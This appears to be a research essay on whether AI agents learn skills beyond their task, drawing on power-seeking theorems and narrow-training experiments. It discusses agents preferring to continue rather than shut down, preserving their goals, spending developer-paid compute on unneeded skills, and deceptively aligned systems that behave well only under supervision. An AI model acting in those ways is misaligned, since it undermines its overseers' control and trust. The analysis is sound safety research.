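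Copying changes the calculation more than anything else. Ben-Porath's model starts from the fact that people cannot buy skills ready-made and must help produce their own. Software doesn't have this limitation, and Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might download skills. If 1,000 copies of the coding agent can share what one of them learns, they recover the 40 hours after 80 uses in total, an average of 0.08 uses each. Learning also beats hiring after an average of about 0.13 uses each, since the copies would have to pay the hiring fee every time.

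Sharing a skill as a 5,000-token set of instructions adds 4 cents each time a model at Fable 5.2's price reads them, or $40,000 over a million jobs. At that scale it may be cheaper to train the skill into a model's parameters. The cost of training depends on the size of the model, the number of examples and the work of preparing and checking them. Suppose a developer spends $5,000 in all to adapt a small model, which can then do a job for 10 cents that a larger model does for 60 cents. The developer would recover the money after 10,000 jobs, or after 25,000 if the larger model's price fell to 30 cents per job.

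The time needed to learn a skill also depends on what the model can already do, as it did in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. If general training cut the time needed to learn persuasion from 40 hours to 4, a single agent would need to use it only 8 times for learning it to be worthwhile.

Finally, learning a skill may be worthwhile for the developer but not for the agent, or the reverse. A copy that considers only its own job must use a skill 80 times before the time saved makes up for the time spent learning, while the developer needs only 80 uses across all the copies. The developer therefore has a reason to train many skills that no single copy would choose to learn. But if an agent's goal takes no account of the time and computing power it uses, the agent can learn skills that aren't worthwhile for its developer. It might spend 40 hours of computing time, which the developer pays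 for, learning a skill that it will use twice.

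## Whether theorems about power-seeking apply to learning skills

A new skill can be very useful for one goal and useless for another, so knowing how many goals favour learning would help predict what an unfamiliar AI system will do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a mathematical answer. It proves that in certain environments most goals favour keeping options open. But the theorem is about where an agent goes, and it needs some adapting before it can be applied to what an agent learns.

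### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorems concern an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard simplified model of making decisions over time. The model has a fixed list of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R assigns each state a number, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward, where a reward t steps away counts at γᵗ of its full value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and V*(s, γ) is the total that the best policy would collect starting from state s.

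Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average the best achievable total over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. For a very patient agent that can choose among n permanent final states, POWER is n/(n + 1).

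The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single ending A, or right, where it can choose between B and C. The endings have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give A the 5, so going left is best in two cases and going right is best in four. The same holds for any three different numbers, because swapping the rewards of A and B turns every order that favours left into one that favours right, and no two orders become the same one.

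"Most goals" therefore means that, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. The theorem does not establish that most goals an AI system is likely to have would favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply a version of the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

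The proof requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, which Turner and colleagues concede is hard to satisfy. The Pac-Man version applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, since real agents rarely act optimally or see everything that matters, and designers try to choose good reward functions.

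### An agent with nothing to learn

The agent in the theorem already follows the best policy, so it doesn't need to practise or learn how its world works. Turner and colleagues note the odd consequence that, by their definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Similarly, some message may exist that would persuade a coding agent's sceptical manager. If the agent can send any message, it can send that one, so under the theorem it already counts as able to persuade the manager.

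An older model has the same gap. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes how Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided the universe into regions and asked how a superintelligent agent would distribute resources among them. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to if the resources would be more useful elsewhere. Its resources can grow, but the model specifies from the start which actions the agent can take in each region.

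In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five endings. Two of them each require one particular action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. At first the agent acts at random. After some exploration it can choose the best of the three easier endings, and if it ever found those two actions it could choose the best of all five. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6.

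This example is the closest the paper comes to modeling skill learning, and it supports the claim that learning makes an agent more powerful. But the agent improves through undirected exploration, not because it expects a skill to be useful, and the example leaves out the effort of learning. The example also complicates the advice to keep options open. One branch of the environment contains two easy endings, while the other contains one easy ending and the two hidden ones. An optimal agent generally has more power on the second branch, but an agent that can't find the hidden actions has more on the first.

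### Counting outcomes when learning has a cost

To bring learning into the theorem, one can treat a skill as a step that makes new outcomes reachable, and then subtract a cost. The numbers here are an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes without a skill and three more with it. A goal gives each outcome a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and learning costs c on the same scale. The agent should learn only if the best new outcome beats the best old one by more than c. The share of goals for which this is true is

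share = ∫₀^(1−c) 3x² · (1 − (x + c)³) dx

where 3x² is the probability density for the best old outcome having value x, and the bracket is the chance that at least one new outcome is worth more than x + c. If learning is free, the share is 50%, and the other half of goals are indifferent. It falls to about 34% at a cost of 0.1 and 22% at 0.2. The table also gives the results for skills that open fewer or more outcomes.

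| New outcomes (three old ones) | No cost | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 34% | 22% |
| 9 | 75% | 53% | 36% |

General abilities resemble the bottom row, since better planning opens many outcomes at once. Persuading one particular manager is more like the top row.

An option can give an agent more power and still be the worse choice for most goals. With three new outcomes, learning raises the average value of the best available outcome from 3/4 to 6/7, a gain of about 0.107. If learning also subtracts 0.1 from that value, an agent that always learned would do slightly better on average than one that never did, even though not learning is better for about two-thirds of goals. The gains for the remaining goals outweigh the losses for the majority. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another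 to a state with only 2/3, yet the second route is best for two-thirds of goals.

An agent that can already do a lot has less to gain from learning a new skill. If it started with 30 outcomes instead of three, the best of them would be worth more than 0.9 for about 96% of goals. If learning a skill reduced the value the agent obtained by 0.1, it could then be worthwhile for at most about 4% of goals, however many outcomes it opened. This assumes that values have an upper limit. If a new outcome could be worth many times as much as any old one, as a cure for cancer might be, the share of goals that favor learning the skill need not shrink.

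The theorem also implies little about skills that an agent can pick up on demand. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a coding agent can, in one step, load or clear instructions for writing persuasive messages. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, having the instructions loaded adds at most 0.01 to the agent's POWER. The agent therefore has little reason to load them before it needs them, though it does have a reason to keep access to them.

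### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to less perfect agents. It requires only that an agent be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its goal, can change which outcomes it brings about. One of its examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B otherwise. The rule isn't trying to achieve anything, but it chooses B for five of the six settings. If a system can be set in more ways to reach a larger set of outcomes, most settings will lead there, whether or not the system plans well.

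The theorem doesn't cover a rule that chooses A whatever the number is. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It warns that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

For a skill, the crucial assumption is that changing the parameter would change whether the system learns that skill. This is plausible for a large language model, since developers who rewarded sales instead of working code would get a model that is much better at selling. It is much less plausible for the code-only system. Its developers could make it better at web programming or database programming by changing which automatic tests they reward, but no choice of tests would teach it to persuade someone, so for persuasion it is like the rule that always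 chooses A.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what a trained agent would do in a situation that its training didn't cover, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that the agent has learned one of the many goals that would have earned the same rewards in training. Which option best serves the agent's goal can depend on which of these goals it learned.

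The argument compares the reward for shutting down, which the agent collects once, with the reward for a state it can return to again and again. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, shutting down is worth 1 and the repeatable state is worth 0.05 each time. Staying in that state for ever is worth 0.5 in total, so the agent prefers to shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 10 and shutting down only 0.05, so the agent prefers to carry on. Neither state came up in training, so the swap leaves the training rewards unchanged, and training can't have ruled out the swapped version. If the repeatable state is instead worth 0.2 each time, the agent prefers to carry on both before and after the swap. The agent therefore prefers to carry on under more of these goals, provided it cares enough about the future.

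An agent usually gives up much less by not learning a skill than by shutting down. A coding agent that doesn't study persuasion today can keep programming, and can usually study persuasion tomorrow. Krakovna and Kramar's argument is therefore weaker for learning skills than for avoiding shutdown. It would be stronger if the agent had only one chance to learn, for instance because its developers were about to freeze its parameters.

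### Goals chosen at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list are convergent. Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably choose if her desires were sampled at random from all possible desires.

He first distinguishes whether something is useful to have from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. The same distinction applies to abilities. Gaining an ability without giving anything up would never leave Sia worse off, but this is also true of the ability to dance the Macarena, and it doesn't follow that a superintelligent AI will probably dance it.

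Some people reply that learning would have little downside for a superintelligence like Sia. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. His answer seems too strong. If the only downside is time away from her work, and faster learning cuts that time from a month to a minute, then the downside shrinks for nearly any goal her work serves.

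For a single decision, Gallow proves that random desires are as likely to favour any one act over another as the reverse. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to outcome W, he measures how little it leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

Suppose Sia, a hypothetical AI with randomly chosen desires, can take either of two acts with certain results or learn a skill that could lead to any of four equally likely results. If the value she places on each result is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of an act's expected value is 1 for each certain act and 0.5 for learning the skill. Learning is then the best choice about 28% of the time, compared with 33% if all three acts were equally predictable. Gallow suggests that improving her own mind may leave more to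 chance, because Sia can't tell what she will choose once she is cleverer.

Skills are worth learning mostly because they are useful later, which an analysis of a single decision leaves out. When Gallow considers series of decisions, he finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and must take each one or wait for the next. Waiting on the first day is better unless the first prize is the one she most wants, so if her desires are random, waiting is better about 80% of the time. This result agrees with Turner and colleagues, and is the strongest support in Gallow's work for the idea that AI systems would learn skills their objective does not require.

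However, the bias is towards the possibility of more choices, not towards securing them. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Her bias towards further choices makes her more likely to play. An agent with this bias might likewise prefer a risky experiment on its own software to a reliable course of study.

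Gallow's conclusions depend on the assumption that a system's desires are random, and he sets aside the objection that a system trained for a task would probably want to do that task. A coding agent that wants to write code could be far more likely than his calculations suggest to improve at programming, and far less likely to learn to dance.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence, but finds that the thesis often predicts little, because in many situations no option gives clearly more power than the others. For example, learning to persuade and learning to hack make different outcomes possible, and neither set of outcomes contains the other. The paper argues that convergence is more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Few decisions about what to learn offer that chance.

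### What Thorstad thinks is missing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion that AI agents would disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

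This objection is much weaker when the question is only whether an agent would learn a skill. Someone who would never rob a bank might still take a course in negotiation. An agent doesn't have to be very indifferent to human welfare to learn persuasion, so ordinary scruples would stop far fewer agents from learning it than from seizing power.

Another objection applies equally to skills. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and so that developers could make agents safe by adding it. If defenders of the theorem reply that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

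Counting the outcomes that a skill makes possible is equally sensitive to how one divides them up. In the illustration with three old and three new outcomes, a free skill was strictly better for 50% of goals. Dividing each old outcome into ten versions with separate values would reduce this to 9%, since only three of the 33 outcomes would require the skill. If instead the agent also cares whether it learned the skill on the way, each old outcome comes in two versions, learning leads to six of the nine possibilities, and the share rises to 67%. Choosing among these counts requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, but the theorem was meant to work without that knowledge.

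Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. But it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing made the other arrangements unlikely. He thinks reasonably good training could do the same for an AI system. In an earlier paper, he makes the related objection that we can't predict what designers' choices will lead to from theorems that assume nothing about designers.

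Krakovna and Kramar's work is a partial reply, since they count only goals that fit the training equally well. Thorstad might answer that training on a huge variety of text leaves far fewer such goals than training in a simple game. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests they open would be a mistake. But an agent could explain this and still ignore the chests, so what a model says in conversation is weak evidence of its goals.

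Ngo and colleagues argue that training could favour the goals that Thorstad considers unlikely. A deceptively aligned system, which behaves well only while it expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour, would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Such a system would also have a reason to learn what its supervisors notice. This argument works only if the system already has such goals and understands its situation, and the power-seeking theorems establish neither.

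### Whether the goal will last

An agent that learns a skill today to use next month relies on having the same goal then. Gallow found that randomly chosen desires often favour keeping those desires, as Bostrom had expected. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. On their account, an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it.

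A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* tests the paper's argument with an example. Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, but she will lose interest overnight and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. On the paper's view, Marian isn't irrational on either day if she doesn't press it. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she is preventing one.

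Other critics in the discussion put the difference in terms of what an agent adds up. Let Vₜ(sₜ) be how good the state at time t is by the standards of the goal the agent has at that time. An agent could maximise either of

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

One kind of agent judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. A second kind judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then. One critic points out that the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals. It could then achieve them without learning anything difficult. Southan replies that the paper does not predict what agents will do, and he accepts that preserving a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.

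The argument also leaves the case for learning skills mostly intact. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that an agent would normally be irrational to ensure that it will lack the means it needs, and make an exception only "when the means in question is the goal itself". Suppose Marian has to learn to mix paint on the first day and will still want a blue wall on the second. Mixing paint is then an ordinary means, and she would be irrational not to learn it. If she expects to lose interest overnight, learning it is useless to her, just as it would be if someone were about to knock the wall down.

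### Agency, motivation and incentive

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into three groups. The system must be enough of an agent to make plans and act on them, it must have motives that power would help satisfy, and its circumstances must make seeking power better than its best alternative. The same conditions apply to learning a skill on purpose, though they are often easier to meet.

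Agency here includes recognising that one's abilities can change. Turner and colleagues' theorem assumes this recognition, because an optimal policy includes any step that would help. Turner and Tadepalli's version doesn't require planning, so it describes only what a system ends up doing and can't show that the system chose to learn.

An agent has a motive to learn a skill only if it cares about something that happens after it has learned it. Someone who wants power over the world probably has an ambitious, long-term goal, but a coding agent has a motive to learn if it just wants its next ten patches accepted. The theorems can't be used to tell whether training will produce an agent that cares even that far ahead, because they count possible goals without accounting for how likely each one is.

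Counting outcomes is most useful for judging incentives. An attempt to seize power could fail and lead developers to shut the system down, so a cautious agent might try only if it were very likely to succeed. Reading a guide to negotiation carries hardly any such risk, and the developers may even approve. But the benefit is also much smaller, so learning can be the worse choice if it takes a modest amount of time or effort, or if there is an easy alternative, such as asking a colleague to speak to the manager.

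## What training on a narrow task leaves out and what it needs

An agent can plan to learn a skill only if training has already made it able to plan. Researchers often study which skills training produces by using small networks and artificial tasks, because they then know exactly which skills a task requires and can look for each one afterwards. In some of these experiments, networks fail to learn even things that would help with their task. In others, a narrow task is almost unlearnable unless training also includes other tasks.

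### Learning stops when the errors stop

Suppose developers train a network to tell secure programs from insecure ones, and every insecure program in the training set comes from an old project indented with tabs, while the secure ones use spaces. Looking for tabs and looking for security flaws would both give the right answer every time. Tabs are much easier to detect, so the network will probably learn to look for them first.

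What it learns next depends on how strongly each example still pushes it to change. Let m be the network's score in favour of the right answer, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) the probability it gives to that answer. The usual measure of error in such tasks is −log p, which has the slope

∂(−log p)/∂m = −(1 − p)

At first p is about 0.5, so each example pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned about tabs and p has reached 0.999, the push is only 0.001, which is 500 times weaker. Anything else the network could learn from the same examples gets only this weaker push, so it may learn almost nothing about security flaws, even though recognising them would be useful here. This differs from a skill that no example requires, where the slope is zero from the start.

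*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a case where a common feature slowed the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). If s₁ is the strength of one feature in the data and z₂ is the trained network's response to another, feature 1 starves feature 2 when

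dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Making one of two features stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. This has been proved to happen in a simplified model of a very wide network with two classes to tell apart, when the features differ in strength and their learning is linked.

One example is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would give perfect results on the book. Following the arrows does no harm in itself, but it leaves no errors for training to correct, so the network never learns chess.

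In one experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). During training, a digit's colour agreed with its label 80 or 90% of the time. Its shape agreed only 75% of the time, because some labels were deliberately wrong, so colour was the better guide. The network got 91% right in training, but only 24% on test images where colour agreed with the label just 10% of the time. The researchers then added a penalty on large output scores, which stops a network from becoming so confident in one feature that it stops learning others. A network trained with this penalty learned shape as well as colour and got 68% right in the test, close to the 73% of a network that had never seen colour.

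High average accuracy can hide the problem. Pezeshki and colleagues trained another network to label celebrities' hair as blond or dark. It was right 95% of the time overall but only 40% of the time for blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs. The penalty raised its accuracy for blond men to 83% but lowered overall accuracy by about three percentage points. In the digit experiment, though, they chose the penalty's settings with access to the test conditions, which a developer usually wouldn't have.

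There is still no general way to make networks learn features that their task does not require. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests one approach on a task that Shah and colleagues designed in 2020, in which each image joins a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Either half is enough to give the answer, but the digit is easier to learn. When Yunis swapped the digits in the test images, an ordinary network got nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Yunis then restarted training many times, each time blocking the directions in the weights that had mattered most in earlier rounds. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images, which shows that the networks had begun to use the vehicles.

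This method didn't help with larger image networks, but training each new network to represent images differently from earlier ones did. Yunis trained networks on one set of photographs and tested how well what they had learned could be used to classify another set. A single large network reached 25% accuracy, a group of smaller networks trained separately reached 30%, and a group trained to differ from one another reached 36%, so even the large network had evidently not learned some useful features.

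None of the methods clearly improved language modelling, perhaps because predicting text already uses so much of a model's capacity. Some error also always remains in text prediction, because nobody can be certain of the next word. Gradient starvation should therefore limit a large language model less than it limits an image classifier that reaches zero error in training.

### What happens to unused features

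A network can retain some information about a feature that no longer affects its answers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained networks to name only one of the three. They then used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a network's internal activity. In untrained networks, probes could predict all three features well above chance. Training made the feature the task required easier to predict and the other two harder, though still above chance.

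A trained network can therefore hold less information that can be read out about an unneeded feature than a random network does. This also means that traces of an unexpected ability inside a model may not have come from training.

When two features both predicted the answer perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. They could also favour an easy feature over a more reliable one. In a test with strings of ones and zeros, the network relied mainly on an easy feature that matched the right answer 80% of the time, even though a difficult feature matched it 90% of the time.

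Probes could recover single digits of the input about 80% of the time, even when those digits were irrelevant to the task. They could recover the difficult feature, which depended on a combination of digits, only when the network was using it. Most skills are more like the difficult feature. A network might represent who is speaking and what they have asked for without combining these into a prediction of what would change that person's mind.

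A network may also learn information in a form it can use only for the task it was trained on. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats passed by the food and water, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. The paper argues that AI systems mostly lack this ability. For example, a language model trained on a sentence saying that one person is another's son often can't say who the son's parent is, though it easily can if the sentence is in its input.

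This is close to the general view that systems learn only what they need, but it applies mainly to specific pieces of information. Lampinen and colleagues accept that networks generalise well within a family of related tasks, and they note cases where models combined facts from separate training documents, although usually with low accuracy. They found that a system did better on many of their tests when it could look up the relevant past experience, though their lookup always found the right record and a real one would not. Still, an agent that keeps records of its work might later use them for a purpose its training never covered.

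### Recovering what a network has compressed away

A narrowly trained system may later need a feature that its earlier task did not require. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, studied this with pictures of eight imaginary bugs that differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature was enough to sort six of the bugs correctly into good and bad, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers had 207 people learn the task by trial and error, and trained one small network on each person's exact sequence of 240 trials.

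Both the people and the networks tended to learn the simple rule first. When the bugs came in random order, the networks' accuracy on the exceptions fell to an average low of 34% in the first half of training. This is worse than guessing, because the networks were applying the rule to the exceptions too. Their internal activity also became simpler, which the researchers measured with the participation ratio

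PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is how much the activity varies along each independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3 if three directions share it equally. A feature that the network has compressed away causes almost no internal activity, so gradient descent has little to work with when the feature becomes useful. Networks that ended with a higher ratio were much better at the exceptions.

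The order of the examples mattered. When the exceptions came in gradually, 51% of networks ended up following both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 41% when the order was random and 29% when the exceptions came early and then disappeared. The figures for people were 65%, 44% and 19%.

In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues first trained networks on another set of bugs. Some networks needed only one feature, and their participation ratio ended at 1.09. The others had to combine two features, and theirs ended at 2.93. All the networks then learned the task with exceptions. When the order was random, the networks that had started with one feature reached 70.8% accuracy on the exceptions near the end of training, compared with 73.8% for the others. A narrow start made later learning harder, but only by three percentage points in this very small task.

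The chess models that Marosi and Antal trained without any checks also recovered, and very quickly. Those models had to keep track of every piece to predict ordinary moves, so training had preserved most of what they needed. By contrast, the bug networks with a one-feature rule did not need the remaining features for anything else. If the same holds for larger systems, a coding model should learn security quickly, because ordinary debugging already requires it to follow how data moves through a program. A model that has seen only code would probably be much slower to learn what makes people change their minds.

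### Tasks that need other tasks

Training can also be too narrow for its own task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a task based on parity, which is whether a group of digits contains an odd or even number of ones.

For the string 1 0 1 1, one simple task might be to give the parity of the first and fourth digits. Both are ones, so the number of ones is even and the answer is 0. Another might be to give the parity of the second and third digits, which is 1 because they contain a single one. The composite task is to give the parity of all four digits, which is 1 because there are three ones. A network that can already do both simple tasks can find this answer more easily, because it only has to take the parity of their answers, 0 and 1.

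In the experiment, the strings had 64 digits that mattered or might matter, and four simple tasks each used a different set of four. If a₁ to a₄ are the answers to the simple tasks, the composite answer is

y = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) mod 2

which is the parity of 16 digits. Nobody told the networks which digits to use. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Getting close doesn't help either. A network that used 15 of the right digits and missed one would do no better than guessing, because the missing digit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no sign that it is making progress.

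Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained networks on the four simple tasks as well, 27 of 40 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixed training were of the composite task, so the networks that learned it had seen far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone. The 40 failures make a success rate above about 7% unlikely for training on the composite task alone, though such training might still work occasionally.

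They suggest that the networks computed the simple answers in one layer and combined them in the next. Networks with a single hidden layer, which can't do this as easily, learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs and took much longer. These networks still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so some of the benefit of broader training must come from something else.

This is good evidence that a narrow objective can require broad training. But the extra tasks were exact components of the main one, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a network would learn parity better if it also practised chess, or that a system would become a better programmer by learning to sell. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that developers can often train a specialised system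 on data from its field alone, and that driving systems, for instance, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### A patchy version of the simpler task

A network that learns a complicated task may learn only some of the simpler skills that underlie it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines how this could produce jagged competence, meaning strong overall performance with failures on particular inputs.

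In his task, a network receives a series of boards. Each board has four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. The simpler task is to work out the five totals. The extended task is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on whether a hidden switch is on. A high total in slot 1 turns the switch on, a low one turns it off, and one in the middle leaves it unchanged. The network therefore has to combine the current board with information from earlier ones.

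Tsiokos trained networks only on the extended task, then probed them for the totals. The probes could read the exact total for slot 1 on 26–37% of boards before training and 97–98% afterwards. For the other slots, that share fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe could still read those totals on about 38% of boards after training, down from about 60% before, so training made the information harder to read but did not necessarily remove it. In another version, where the prediction could depend on any of the five slots, all five totals became readable on 88–95% of boards.

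Even the part the networks needed was imperfect. Their average predictions were almost exactly right, but after some specially constructed series of boards their probabilities were off by about 0.25, as large an error as having the switch in the wrong position. In a later set of three networks, Tsiokos counted 473 boards that a network had miscategorized, and 433 of them had totals right around the points where the category changes.

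Teaching the simpler task directly didn't solve the problem. Networks that also had to report the totals each misclassified 473 to 815 boards, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained on prediction alone. They had learned the totals fairly well, but their predictions didn't always use them. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the prediction, mistakes fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. A system can therefore have a skill that would help with its task and still not use it.

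These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos ran most versions three times. Large models may behave differently. But if the pattern is general, a coding system that learned some persuasion to explain its patches might do well with a cooperative engineer but badly with an angry customer.

### Removing skills after training

If a narrow task needs broad training, developers could train broadly and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tried removing a skill from a network that had learned two composite parity tasks and the simple tasks that make them up. They pruned the neurons that mattered least to one composite task, aiming to keep that task and remove the other.

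Deleting neurons to remove the unwanted skill soon lowered performance on the wanted task, because the two skills shared neurons. A little more training could restore that performance. But even after researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, further training could often partly restore the unwanted one too. How entangled the tasks were varied a lot from one network to another.

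They got better results by training on the wanted task with an added penalty before pruning:

R = Σ over neurons of √(Σ θᵢ²)

where the inner sum covers all the weights going into and out of a neuron. Ordinary weight decay pulls less and less on a weight as it gets smaller, so the weight never quite reaches zero. This penalty pulls on a neuron with the same force however small its weights are, so it can switch off a neuron that contributes little. After 10,000 steps with the penalty, they could delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and they could no longer recover the other one.

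Skills were harder to separate in language models. The researchers deleted neurons from a model with about a billion parameters, then trained it further on Python programs. After enough of this training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least to Python. With their method, they found no sign of a separate group of Python neurons. They didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so a smaller model that is good at Python may still know a good deal about other things.

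However, a developer who already had a general model could reach a given level at Python with less data by pruning it than by training a small model from scratch. This gives developers another reason to start from a general model, and some of that model's other skills may survive the pruning.

Skills that share weights are also easy to damage by accident. Tsiokos started with a network that worked out the totals perfectly for 1,555 test sequences, and then trained it further on prediction alone, a task that still used the totals but didn't need every one of them to be exact. After a single update, the network got only 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right in three runs. Updates with a tenth of the learning rate left at least 1,468 right in each run. When he blocked the changes that came from the prediction task, all 1,555 stayed right.

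### The part that chance plays

A network's random starting values can also mislead researchers about the effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the models' results fell into a high group and a low group. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, skill may appear to jump suddenly just because one model landed in the low group and the next larger one in the high group.

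*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested whether such a skill appears because a model learns where to look in a text. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers, which requires looking back to the right place in the list. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The researchers then took a model from just before it gained the skill and gave it only the later model's pattern of where to look. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of what the model needed was largely in place already.

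Parity is hard for much the same reason. In another of their tests, a model had to work out the parity of three out of 16 digits for each digit of its answer. It went through long stretches without progress, followed by sudden improvements. When the researchers steered it towards the right digits, it learned almost immediately. The simple tasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiment may have helped similarly, by making it easier for the network to find which digits mattered.

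When training succeeds in 27 of 40 runs, a single run has about a one in three chance of failing. Three runs would all fail only about 3% of the time, but nobody trains a leading commercial model three times to check for this. Luck may matter less for large models, but the skills in these experiments were very simple, and harder ones might depend on luck even in a large model.

### When a narrow objective yields a narrow system

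A narrow objective is most likely to yield a narrow system when training starts from random numbers, the examples cover only the task, and the network can learn the task directly from them. Under these conditions, a network may turn out narrower than its developers wanted, as the tab detector would. Making shortcuts harder to use then makes the system broader, but only in ways that help with the task. In Tsiokos's experiment, for example, the networks kept track of all five totals when any of them might matter.

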